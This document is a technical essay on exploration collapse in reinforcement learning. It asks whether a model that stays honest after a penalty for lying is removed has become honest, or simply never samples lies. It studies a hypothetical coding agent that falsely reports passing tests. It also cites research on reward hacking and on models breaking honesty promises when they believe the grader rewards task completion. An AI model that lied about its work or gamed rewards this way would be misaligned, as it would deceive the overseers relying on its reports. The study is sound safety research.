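# Exploration collapse as an explanation of honesty that persists after a penalty for lying is removed

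## What are the rival explanations when honesty outlasts its penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Exploration collapse can occur during this process, when the model tries some kind of action so rarely that training gets almost no information about how that action would score. The idea matters for AI safety because it offers an unflattering explanation of good behavior. A model that stopped lying when lies were penalized may stay honest even after lies would score higher, simply because it never tries one that training could reward.

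Suppose a coding agent repairs programs and then reports whether the tests pass. Its developers give it 1 point for reporting success and 0.4 for honestly reporting failure. They also rerun the tests and deduct 1 point for a false report of success. When a repair has failed, a lie earns 1 − 1 = 0 and the truth earns 0.4, so the agent learns to admit failure. Later the reruns become too expensive and the developers stop them. A lie now earns 1 point and the truth still earns 0.4, but after thousands more training tasks the agent still reports its failures honestly.

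The agent is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a scheme in which a separate reward model scores a model's report on its own last answer, and those scores never affect the reward for the answer itself. Rewards for false claims are ordinary too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A reward that relies on tests therefore rewards the claim "this program is correct" whenever the tests miss the bug.

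If the agent keeps admitting failure month after month, it may have become honest. There are at least three other explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what would happen next.

### Terms

A model's policy is the probability distribution from which it samples answers to a prompt. The reward is the number a grader assigns to an answer. In on-policy training, the model learns only from answers it has just sampled, so the grader never scores an answer the model doesn't sample.

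Here, a lie is a statement that the model has the information to know is false. If the coding agent never ran the tests, its false report is a mistake or a guess, and telling that apart from a lie takes some work in practice. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) asks a customer-service model a neutral question about what a customer is owed, and scores the later conversation for lies only if the model answered correctly. Anthropic researchers have similarly checked whether the model answers truthfully once the pressure to lie is gone.

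The lie rate, q, is the probability that an answer sampled from the policy for a given prompt is deceptive. The payoff gap, Δ, is the reward for lying, after any penalty, minus the reward for honesty. In the example, Δ is −0.4 while the developers rerun the tests and +0.6 after they stop.

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model can learn whether honesty or deception earns more reward only from a group that contains both honest and deceptive answers.

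Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the form that *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives, training maximizes the average of

r − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where r is the reward, λ sets the strength of the charge, and the reference is the model as it stood just after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before reinforcement learning. The choice of reference matters here. If the reference model lied now and then, the KL penalty pulls an honest policy back toward occasional lying. If the developers take the honest, penalized model as their new reference, the same term holds the lying down.

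Entropy measures the randomness of a policy's outputs. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as probability spreads over more answers. A steep fall in entropy during training, called entropy collapse, can accompany exploration collapse, but the two are different. The coding agent could have high entropy because it phrases its admissions of failure in many ways, and still never sample a lie.

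### Four explanations

The first explanation is unsampled lying. The penalty drove q so low that training now samples almost no lies, so rewarding them has almost no effect. (The next section explains why this follows from how the updates work.) If training continues with lying rewarded, this explanation predicts that q will stay flat near zero for a long time. It also predicts that q will climb once a few lies get into the training batches, by luck or because someone puts them there, since training will then reward them.

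*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a roughly similar result for reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A 7-billion-parameter model was first fine-tuned on data from which every example of hacking had been removed, then given the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run. However, that model had never picked up the hack, which is different from learning it and then losing it under a penalty. It also became good at the real task, with a true reward of about 0.78, so it had less to gain from cheating.

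Contrary to the premise, honesty may persist because it still earns more reward than lying. The developers computed Δ from the reward rules, but what honesty earns also depends on how good the model is at the honest task. In Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r if it succeeds, which happens with probability p. Honesty has the higher expected reward when p·r is greater than b, and training can raise p. In one of their runs, a model trained with a high reward for honesty raised its success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87. When they then cut that reward, p·r/b was 0.95 at the old success rate, which would favor bluffing, but 1.06 at the new one, and the model stayed honest. Bottman and Oblomkov also report that bluffs reappeared after the cut and lost out to honest attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stayed honest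 in that run because it never sampled lies.

If honesty still earns more reward than lying, the lie rate should be low but lies should still turn up in the samples, and the honesty should last only as long as the model's own success keeps Δ negative. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports the second prediction with evidence from reward hacking. It limited how many correct answers could count toward each training update, and the tighter the limit, the sooner two small models went back to hacking after a spell of legitimate work. In the coding example, lying plainly earns more reward once the agent has failed a task, so this explanation would require the agent to fail so rarely that it hardly ever has occasion to lie.

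The model may also be honest because it has learned to do whatever it believes the grader wants, and it still believes the grader wants honesty. "Believes" here means that the model would act differently if it had different information about the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. They then gave the copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit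 promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that whether a model keeps its promises can depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that this dependence can strengthen over a training run. The experiment didn't involve removing a penalty, so it doesn't measure how long such honesty lasts in training.

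If the coding agent is honest in this way, it will stay honest under the new rewards for as long as it remains misinformed about them. It could then start lying abruptly, without any training on lies. A sentence in the prompt saying that nobody reruns the tests any more might be enough to cause the change.

The remaining explanation is that the model has become honest in general, as the developers hoped. If so, the penalty taught it something broader than "do not misreport test results", and it is also honest in situations where lying was never penalized. Some results suggest that training can generalize in this way. OpenAI researchers report evidence that reinforcement learning toward beneficial traits in one domain, such as honesty in conversations about health, can improve behavior in others. In *Countdown-Code*, stronger penalties for hacking in the training task also lowered hacking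 on coding benchmarks outside it, from 0.38 to 0.15 on one and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. But this generalization is modest, because the training task and the benchmarks all involve coding.

Some of the coding agent's honesty may predate the penalty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing the question, sampling again or adding noise to the model's internal activations flips deceptive answers to moral dilemmas more easily than honest ones. They describe honesty as the more stable default. If that holds for the coding agent, the penalty does not explain all of its honesty.

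Continued training can still wear away a disposition toward honesty. If the agent samples a lie and the lie gets more reward than the truth, the update favors the lie, whatever made the agent honest until then. The disposition explanation therefore predicts that q should rise more slowly once lies appear, and that it should be low on kinds of prompt the penalty never covered.

The explanations can also combine, because the absence of sampled lies explains why training doesn't change the honest behavior, while a disposition or a belief about the grader explains what produces it. An honest disposition could be why the agent samples no lies, and the absence of lies could then keep the new reward from changing that disposition. An agent that is honest only because it expects punishment will also sample no lies, so it will receive no evidence that the punishment has stopped. The essay *Shaping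 the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which parts of "policy and motivation space" are exposed to the reward. It uses "motivation" to mean high-level features inside the model that shape its outputs, and makes no claim about felt desires.

If q is close enough to zero, all four explanations predict that the coding agent will keep admitting its failures for some time. Its continued honesty therefore does not show that it has an honest disposition, or settle which explanation is true. A later section discusses tests that might distinguish the four.

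### The hot stove effect

The idea that a stable habit may reflect missing information is older than language models. Organization theorists call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. Observers commonly find that people and institutions avoid risk and resist change, and they usually attribute this to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, showed that the ordinary habit of repeating what has worked can produce the same pattern.

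The mechanism depends on learners correcting their overestimates but not their underestimates. Suppose a restaurant is good on most nights and a newcomer visits on a bad one. She does not go back, so nothing corrects her low opinion. Had she come on an unusually good night, she would have returned, had an average meal and lowered her opinion. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell states this as a general rule for learners that pursue options they rate well and avoid options they rate badly. He also extends it to learners that sample a disliked option less often without dropping it. That version is closer to a language model, whose sampling probabilities become very small but normally do not reach zero.

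The coding agent's case is similar but differs in two ways. The newcomer was unlucky, whereas the agent's experience of lying was accurate at the time and the payoff changed later. She also has an opinion of the restaurant that someone could argue her out of, whereas GRPO keeps no running estimate of what a lie is worth. It only shifts the probabilities of answers, so the agent may have no mistaken estimate to correct, just an answer that has become very unlikely. The part of the comparison that applies best is Denrell and March's warning against inferring a trait from behavior that limited experience would also produce.

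### How directly has anyone tested this?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a penalty for lying, removed the penalty, and kept training while lying was rewarded. The evidence comes from experiments that have only some of these features.

Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to testing this with a language model, but they cut the reward for honesty rather than removing a penalty for lying, and in their main example honesty still brought more reward than lying after the cut. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that the amount of exploration and the strength of the KL penalty both affect whether a model trained against a lie detector ends up honest or evasive. They compared training methods and did not switch the detector off partway through training.

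Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, varied the strength of a penalty on a model that had begun to answer questions about videos without using the order of events in them. The penalty worked much better before the habit formed than after. This looks like path dependence, where a policy depends on the order of past rewards as well as on the current reward. Xu calls the effect only "hysteresis-like" because showing true hysteresis would require raising the penalty and then lowering it to see whether the model changes back at a different level, a test the paper leaves to future work.

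In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, training toward honesty reduced lying in a customer-service setting, but rewards that favored the company's interests did not raise lying beyond noise. So a model can fail to take up profitable lies even if it was never trained with a penalty that was later removed. An experiment on removed penalties would need a comparison model that was never penalized, or researchers might credit the penalty for honesty that the model would have shown without it.

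Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, tested the full sequence, good conduct first and then reward for the task alone, on small neural networks. They trained the networks to choose between completing a task and observing a rule, then moved them to an environment that rewarded only the task. One network learned by reinforcement from its own actions, and by the end of the first phase it followed the rule with certainty in the situations it had met. After about ten exposures to each situation in the new environment, it broke the rule every time. The same kind of network followed the rule throughout if its training kept replaying the earlier situations, but replay also retained the old rewards, so the incentive to behave had not really gone away. Brennan and colleagues propose running both orders of training on a language model and regard the outcome there as open.

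Their quick reversal counts against the expectation that unsampled misconduct stays unsampled. Part of the reason may be that rule-following earned nothing in the second environment, while the coding agent still gets 0.4 for telling the truth. A near-certain habit could fade because a rare violation was sampled and rewarded, or because the training method makes any action less likely when it scores below some expected level, even if the sample contains no better action. GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group, which rules out the second explanation when every answer in the group is honest and earns the same reward.

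## Why does a policy that never lies learn nothing from a better payoff for lying?

The reward for lying can affect the coding agent only through the lies it samples. How well this protects its honest behavior depends on how rare those lies are, and we can work out that relationship in a simplified case with only two possible answers.

### The gradient with two possible answers

Suppose a repair has failed and the agent can either lie about it or admit it. Let z be the log-odds of lying, i.e. the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q), so that

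q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts quantities like z, which can take any value, and the model converts them into probabilities. A lie rate of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, a rate of 0.01 to z ≈ −4.6, and a rate of 0.0001 to z ≈ −9.2.

If honesty earns R, a lie earns R + Δ, and the average reward is

J = (1 − q)R + q(R + Δ) = R + qΔ.

Policy-gradient training moves z in whichever direction raises J, by an amount proportional to the slope of J. The slope of q with respect to z is q(1 − q), which gives

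dJ/dz = q(1 − q)Δ.

The payoff gap Δ sets the direction of the update to z, and a bigger gap makes the update bigger. The factor q is how often the policy samples a lie, and 1 − q is how far a sampled lie moves z per unit of reward. For a policy that rarely lies, 1 − q is close to 1, so a single sampled lie can have a large effect.

With the coding agent's gap of 0.6, the slope is 0.15 at q = 0.5, about 0.006 at q = 0.01 and about 0.00006 at q = 0.0001. The last figure is 2,500 times smaller than the first, although the reward for lying is the same in both cases. The same factor weakened the penalty's effect while it was in force. Each drop in q left fewer lies to punish, so the lie rate fell more and more slowly and never reached zero.

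With any number of answers, the slope for each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*). The paper also proves that plain policy-gradient training on sampled answers converges in probability to the best answer, for a single repeated situation with noise-free rewards. Under those conditions the coding agent would eventually go back to lying, because z has no stable value before that point. So in this simple model, exploration collapse can explain lasting honesty only over training runs of realistic length, though the return time (discussed in the next section) could be very long.

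Some other training methods lack even that guarantee. Mei and colleagues show that natural policy gradient, which converges faster with exact gradients, can settle permanently on a worse answer when it relies on samples. In the version they study, every sampled answer with a positive reward becomes more likely, even if a better answer exists. Honest reports worth 0.4 would then become more likely, and lies less likely, simply because the policy keeps sampling honest reports.

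### One GRPO update

GRPO avoids that problem by comparing answers within a group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the n answers in its group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose k of the n answers are lies. The group's mean reward is R + (k/n)Δ, so each lie has an advantage of (1 − k/n)Δ and each honest answer has −(k/n)Δ. Adding up what all n answers do to z gives a total push of

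k(n − k)Δ/n.

When one report in a group of eight is a lie, the coding agent's mean reward is 0.475. The lie gets an advantage of 0.525, each honest report gets −0.075, and the push toward lying is 0.525. When no report is a lie, the reward for lying doesn't enter the calculation. Every report earns the mean of 0.4, so every advantage is zero and so is the push toward lying.

Averaged over the number of lies a group might contain, the push is

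(n − 1)q(1 − q)Δ,

which is the earlier gradient multiplied by n − 1. Bottman and Oblomkov prove this formula for a more general case, in which the reward can vary among answers of the same kind. That covers a grader who prefers some honest reports to others, perhaps because they are clearer. In an all-honest group the advantages still add up to zero, so training may change how the agent words its admissions, but in the two-answer model it leaves the odds of lying alone.

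So only mixed groups produce a learning signal, and a group of n answers is mixed with probability 1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n. For groups of eight, this is 7.7% at q = 0.01 and 0.08% at q = 0.0001. Unmixed groups are common in ordinary training too. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 math problems with recorded success rates.

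PPO, which GRPO is based on, compares each answer with a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group average. It can therefore make honest reports less likely even when the batch contains no lies, but only while those reports score below the prediction. In the coding example, honest reports get the same reward before and after the change, so if the prediction was accurate before, they still won't score below it.

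### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which has an odd effect on rare answers. Bottman and Oblomkov leave this step out, as does a variant called Dr. GRPO.

With one lie among n answers, the standard deviation is |Δ|√(n − 1)/n. The lie's advantage before the division is Δ(n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other cancels the size of Δ and leaves

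+√(n − 1) if lying pays more, and −√(n − 1) if it pays less.

In a group of eight, a lone lie gets an advantage of about 2.65 whether it earns 0.6 more than honesty or 600 more. Raising the payoff to bring lying back would therefore not increase this advantage. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for models that rarely answer a question and mostly abstain.

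The division increases a lone lie's advantage about fivefold in the coding example, from 0.525 to 2.65. For rewards of 0 and 1, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a nearly threefold increase in groups of eight and up to a tenfold increase in groups of 64 to 128. Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of the whole update, √(k(n − k))/n, leads to a similar conclusion, since one lie among eight answers produces about two-thirds of the update that an even split would.

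This makes the update from each lie larger, but it doesn't make the lie more likely to appear. According to Che and colleagues, once an answer's probability is well below 1/n, the average update under standardized GRPO is again proportional to that probability.

Discarding the size of the payoff can also change the direction of learning when payoffs are uncertain. Che and colleagues study a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4.5 for a wrong answer. Answering earns more reward on average than abstaining only if the model is right more than 82% of the time. But when one response in a group of n answers and the rest abstain, standardization gives that answer +√(n − 1) if it is right and −√(n − 1) if it is wrong, so training favors answering as soon as the model is right more than half the time. The same applies to a penalty that depends on catching the lie. If the coding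 agent's developers caught only 40% of false reports, standardized training would on balance reinforce rare lies, however large the deduction.

### The KL penalty fades as well

The pull of a KL penalty toward a reference model that sometimes lied might seem to offer a way out. Che and colleagues show why it can fail. Write z₀ for the reference model's log-odds of lying. With the KL penalty included, the slope becomes

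q(1 − q)[Δ − λ(z − z₀)].

The factor q(1 − q) multiplies the effect of the KL penalty as well as the payoff gap. Suppose the reference model lies 10% of the time, the current policy lies at a rate of 0.0001, and λ is 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues treat as typical. The KL term then adds about 0.35 to the payoff gap of 0.6, but the factor still multiplies the sum by about 0.0001. The effect of a penalty with the two distributions swapped, KL(reference ‖ policy), would not shrink in this way, but that penalty is not the usual choice.

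They also tested their account on language models, with answering rather than lying as the action that disappears. Under a rule that penalized wrong answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Once it had stopped, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both measured zero. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model started answering again late in training. The experiment shows that a language model can stop sampling an action it can still perform, though ceasing to answer is different from ceasing to lie.

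### Rare lies and lies that never appear

The formulas so far describe averages over many possible runs, but developers usually have only one, and its outcome depends on whether the agent ever lies during it. Bottman and Oblomkov's training setup, for example, uses 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each, or 512 samples. Suppose every prompt gives the agent an opportunity to lie, and the lie rate stays fixed until the first lie.

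| Lie rate q | Expected lies per step | Chance of at least one lie in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1 | about 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 99.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 5% |

An agent with a lie rate of 0.0001 would look completely honest in most tests. A developer who read 1,000 of its reports on failed repairs would have about a 90% chance of finding no lie. But 100 training steps would almost certainly include at least one lie, and about five on average, and each would get more reward than the honest reports beside it. The new payoff can therefore reinforce lying in this agent, even if the first few lies have little effect.

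If the policy lies at a rate of one in a million, 95% of such runs contain no lie. In those runs the reward for lying has no effect, so with the same random seed, a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 would produce the same model. The other 5% of runs contain a lie, which training reinforces. The gradient averaged over all runs is a tiny, steady push toward lying, but this doesn't describe what happens in any single run.

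So a low lie rate slows learning but doesn't block it unless the run contains no lies at all. Whether a run contains a lie depends on its length, the batch size and the number of occasions for lying, as well as on the model. At a lie rate of one in a million, a run of 10,000 steps would have about a 99.4% chance of sampling a lie. If only a fifth of the coding agent's repairs fail, a lie rate of 0.0001 on those failures gives about a 64% chance of a lie in 100 steps, compared with 99.4% if every repair failed.

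Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This would raise the number of lies per step, but Che and colleagues calculate that for rare answers it brings no gain per sampled answer. At a lie rate of one in a million, filling a batch of 64 mixed groups would take around 64 million answers.

Sampler settings can also keep a rare lie from ever appearing in training. Bottman and Oblomkov sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the more likely option. In a choice between two words, a temperature of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so a lie told one time in ten at a temperature of 1 would come up about once in 3.5 billion samples. The relevant q is the rate at which the training sampler produces lies, which can be far lower than the rate users would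 see at a different temperature.

### A probability of exactly zero

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes standardized GRPO with a KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1. In its idealized version, each round of training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference model's probability of success on a prompt is strictly between 0 and 1, training can only settle at a higher probability. If that probability is zero, it stays at zero, because zero times any factor is zero. Once lying earns the higher reward, it counts as "success" in this analysis, so a policy trained from a reference model that has zero probability of lying never learns to lie.

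A language model's output probabilities are normally above zero, though, and the idealized result is very different for any positive probability. With λ = 0.1 and the small constant that Mroueh adds to the plots for numerical stability, the formula raises a success rate of one in a million to almost 1 in a single round, because the analysis uses exact averages, as if each round drew unlimited samples. A real run with 512 samples per step would most likely draw no successes and stay where it was. The theorem therefore describes a practical run better than its strict condition suggests, but only until the run samples the rare answer.

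Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. Its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%, but among a few randomly chosen problems, those with a measured success rate of zero at the start barely improved. He estimated each rate from 50 samples, so a problem measured at zero could have had a true success rate of several percent. Those problems may also have been too hard for the model, whereas a model that has stopped lying normally still has the ability to lie. The result agrees with the theory but is weak evidence about behavior that a penalty has suppressed.

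### More than two answers, more than one prompt

A real agent can lie in many ways. It can write that all tests pass, invent a test log, or mention the tests that passed and leave out the one that failed. The lie rate is the total probability of all these lies. A thousand different false reports, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to 0.001, or about one lie every two training steps. So showing that a particular lie has become very rare doesn't show that lying has. But a lie that takes several actions can be much rarer than any one of them. If the agent has to edit a log and then cite it, and does each independently with a probability of 1%, it will do both only once in 10,000 attempts.

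Lie rates also differ between prompts. Suppose the agent lies 10% of the time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. Its average lie rate is 0.0001, the same as in the middle row of the table, but all the lies occur on the prompts where the temptation is strongest. Such a prompt would come up about once every 16 steps and produce a mixed group more than half the time.

Training on that prompt also affects the others, because the agent uses the same weights for all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to first order, the change in the log-odds on one prompt is a sum over the prompts in the batch. Each term is the push from one prompt in the batch, multiplied by a measure of how similarly the log-odds on the two prompts depend on the weights. A few tempting prompts could therefore raise the lie rate on prompts where the agent has never sampled a lie.

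The push may even come from tasks where the repair worked and "the tests pass" is true. If the agent sometimes reports failure on such tasks by mistake, training will push it toward reporting success, and some of that push will carry over to failed repairs. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this carry-over in two small code models that judged whether programs were correct or buggy. In the two models, an update on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs 0.89 and 0.99 times as far as an update on other buggy programs did.

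The effect was visible in training. On a logic task where honest attempts earned slightly more reward on average than bluffs, models that began 99% honest fell to between 84% and 94% before recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov trace the dip to problems where the bluff's verdict was correct. In another run, they trained one of the code models only on buggy programs. After 30 steps, the share of correct programs it called correct had fallen from 80% to zero.

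## How long can the effect of a removed penalty last?

If the coding agent still lies occasionally in training after the reruns stop, the new payoff will eventually bring the lying back. In the two-answer model, how long this takes depends on the penalty's size and duration. Other mechanisms could keep the agent honest permanently, and the two cases might look the same in the training logs for thousands of steps.

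### Delay, path dependence and hysteresis

Suppose two copies of the agent train for 500 steps under the same rewards, which favor lying, but only one was penalized for lying beforehand. If the copies behave differently at the end, the outcome is path-dependent.

The difference between the two copies may be temporary, with the penalized copy learning the same policy more slowly. Or it may be permanent, because the same rewards allow two stable policies and each copy has settled into a different one. In that case, slowly raising and then lowering the payoff gap could reveal hysteresis, where the agent starts lying at a larger gap than the one at which it stops.

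With exact gradients, the two-answer model allows only a delay, since no honest policy is stable while Δ is positive.

### The return time

The formulas in this part come from working through the two-answer model, not from a published paper, and nobody appears to have tested them on a language model. Let η be the learning rate and treat training as continuous. The log-odds of lying then change at the rate

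dz/dt = ηΔq(1 − q).

The factor q(1 − q) equals 1/(2 + 2 cosh z), where cosh z is (e^z + e^(−z))/2. Moving it to the other side gives

(2 + 2 cosh z) · dz/dt = ηΔ.

The left side is the rate of change of 2z + 2 sinh z, where sinh z is (e^z − e^(−z))/2. So this quantity changes by ηΔ at every step, whatever the current lie rate is.

A penalty phase of T steps at a gap of −a lowers the quantity by ηaT. Once the gap becomes +b, the quantity rises by ηb per step, and it is back where it started after

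return time = T · a/b.

If the penalty lasts 200 steps with a = 1 and lying is then rewarded with b = 0.5, the return time is 400 steps. The learning rate and the original lie rate cancel out. For the coding agent, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, so it would take 200 steps to undo 300 steps of penalty. The formula also holds for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, because it requires only that the average update to z be Δ times a function of the current lie rate alone.

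The lie rate climbs slowly at first and then faster. While lies are rare, 1/q falls by an almost constant amount per step, ηb(1 − q)². A rise in the lie rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers 1/q from 1,000 to 500, so it takes about half of the return time. The table continues the 400-step example for a model that lied 10% of the time before the penalty, with η = 5.

| Steps since the penalty ended | Lie rate |
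|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.13% |
| 200 | 0.20% |
| 300 | 0.40% |
| 350 | 0.77% |
| 390 | 3.1% |
| 400 | 10% |
| 410 | 89% |

A developer who stopped after 300 steps would see a lie rate below half a percent and might conclude that the honesty would last. But after 10,000 steps with the penalty and 500 without it, a developer shouldn't expect a visible change unless b is much larger than a. Honesty that lasts far longer than T·a/b is more informative, because slow gradients alone cannot explain it. It still wouldn't prove an honest disposition, because other training that the formula leaves out, such as fine-tuning on honest examples, also lowers the lie rate.

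The formula describes average behavior, so it is reliable only when there are enough lies to average over. If each step uses N samples, one penalized lie lowers z by about ηa/N. After T steps of penalty the lie rate is roughly 1/(ηaT), so another T steps at that rate would produce about N/(ηa) lies. In the example, with 512 samples per step, that is about 100 lies, and the formula should be fairly accurate. If the learning rate were 100 times higher, a single lie would change z by about 1, and the next 200 steps would produce only about one lie. Some runs would then recover early and others much later. The rapid collapse of Che and colleagues' small model shows that real training can take steps this large.

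The same calculation shows how a test for hysteresis could mislead. Suppose a researcher raises the payoff gap steadily from −1 to +1 while training continues. The lie rate falls during the first half of the sweep and rises during the second, returning to its starting value only when the gap reaches +1. This would look like hysteresis even though the model has no second stable policy. Changing the speed of the sweep wouldn't help, because a slower sweep also gives the penalty longer to act. To see that the effect is only a delay, the researcher would have to hold the gap at some positive value and keep training.

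### Standardized rewards and Adam

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the result independent of the sizes of a and b. For a large group, the standard deviation is |Δ|√(q(1 − q)), so z changes by η√(q(1 − q)) per step, upward if lying earns more reward and downward if it earns less. The quantity that changes at a constant rate is now 4 sinh(z/2), and the return time is T. The return time falls from 400 steps to 200 in the example and rises from 200 to 300 for the coding agent. It is the same for small groups, because the payoff gap still affects only the direction of the average update.

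The optimizer may also matter. Adam, a common choice for training language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradient. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) warns that this can counteract the damping of small gradients and speed up both convergence and entropy collapse. In the paper's example, where a policy chooses a single number, Adam's default settings weakened the damping.

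If the reward for lying were the only source of gradients, Adam would move z by about the same amount at every step. The return time would again be about T, but the lie rate would grow by a constant factor per step instead of staying almost flat for most of that time. In a real run, the same weights also receive gradients from many other tasks, so Adam's estimate of gradient size would mostly reflect those tasks, and the rare lies would get little extra weight.

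### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the slope is q(1 − q)[Δ − λ(z − z₀)], where z₀ is the reference model's log-odds of lying. The bracket falls steadily as z rises, so it equals zero at exactly one point, z = z₀ + Δ/λ. In terms of probabilities, the best policy satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [q_ref/(1 − q_ref)] · e^(Δ/λ),

where q_ref is the reference model's lie rate. Suppose q_ref is 0.05 and λ is 0.1. At a payoff gap of −1, the optimal lie rate is about 0.0000024. At +0.5, it is about 0.89.

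The objective has a single optimum for each payoff gap, and exact gradients lead toward it from either side. If the model stays honest at a gap of +0.5, either training hasn't reached the optimum or the developers are wrong about the gap. A small change in the gap can move the optimum sharply. With λ = 0.01, raising the gap from 0 to 0.1 takes the optimal lie rate from 5% to 99.9%. Such a jump, called a policy cliff, differs from hysteresis because it happens at the same payoff gap whether the gap is rising or falling.

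Lying also returns sooner if the reference model sometimes lied. At a lie rate of 0.001, the KL penalty in this example adds about 0.4 to the payoff gap. This raises the effective gap from −1 to about −0.6 while the penalty for lying is in force, and from +0.5 to about +0.9 after it is removed.

The result is different if the developers adopt the honest model as their new reference when they remove the penalty. With q_ref = 0.001, the optimal lie rate at a gap of +0.5 is only 13%, and with q_ref = 0.0001 it is about 1.5%. The model could then stay mostly honest however long training continued, even if it explored well. This is path dependence, but it comes from the objective, because the new reference model was trained under the old penalty.

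Standardizing rewards weakens the KL penalty's effect on rare lies. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, point out that GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation but not the KL penalty, so the KL penalty's effective strength changes with the policy. In groups of eight, a rare lie has the same average effect as it would with a payoff gap of −2.65 or +2.65, whatever the size of the real gap. With q_ref = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the optimal lie rate while lying is penalized is then about 2 in 10 trillion. No practical run would get that low, but the KL penalty would no longer stop the decline while sampling could still find lies.

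### When sampling locks a policy in

Learning from samples allows natural policy gradient to settle permanently on honesty even after lying starts to earn more reward. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trace this risk partly to the baseline, a number that many algorithms subtract from each reward before updating the policy.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes individual updates but not their average. If the baseline is lower than the reward for honesty, every sampled honest answer becomes more likely, so the policy samples honest answers more often and reinforces them further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. If the baseline is higher, every sampled honest answer becomes less likely and the policy keeps trying alternatives, which they call non-committal behavior.

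Committal updates can be harmless if they slow down as the policy becomes more certain. Chung and colleagues study a choice between two options worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1 in one set of simulations. In an example that applies this setup to a removed penalty, lying is worth 1, honesty is worth 0, and the lie rate starts at 0.001. The policy learns from one answer at a time, with a step size of 0.1.

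Natural policy gradient divides each update by the probability of the sampled answer. Honest answers are nearly certain, so this division barely changes their updates, and each honest answer lowers z by about 0.1. The lie rate then falls by about a tenth per sample. The chances of a lie on each future sample add up to about 1%, so about 99% of runs would never sample a lie again.

Plain policy gradient lowers z by only 0.1·q for each honest answer. The lie rate still falls, but more and more slowly. After many samples it is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the chances of a lie on each answer add up without limit. With the same starting point and step size, the policy has about a 99% chance of sampling a lie within 6,000 answers.

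Chung and colleagues simulated natural policy gradient with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse option. Mei and colleagues introduce the committal rate, which describes how aggressively an algorithm commits to what it has sampled, and use it to determine whether the algorithm is certain to reach the best policy. They also prove that an algorithm with access only to the rewards of its own samples can be certain to reach the best policy, but only if its shortfall shrinks no faster than about 1/t. If it learns faster than that, it has some chance of never reaching the best policy.

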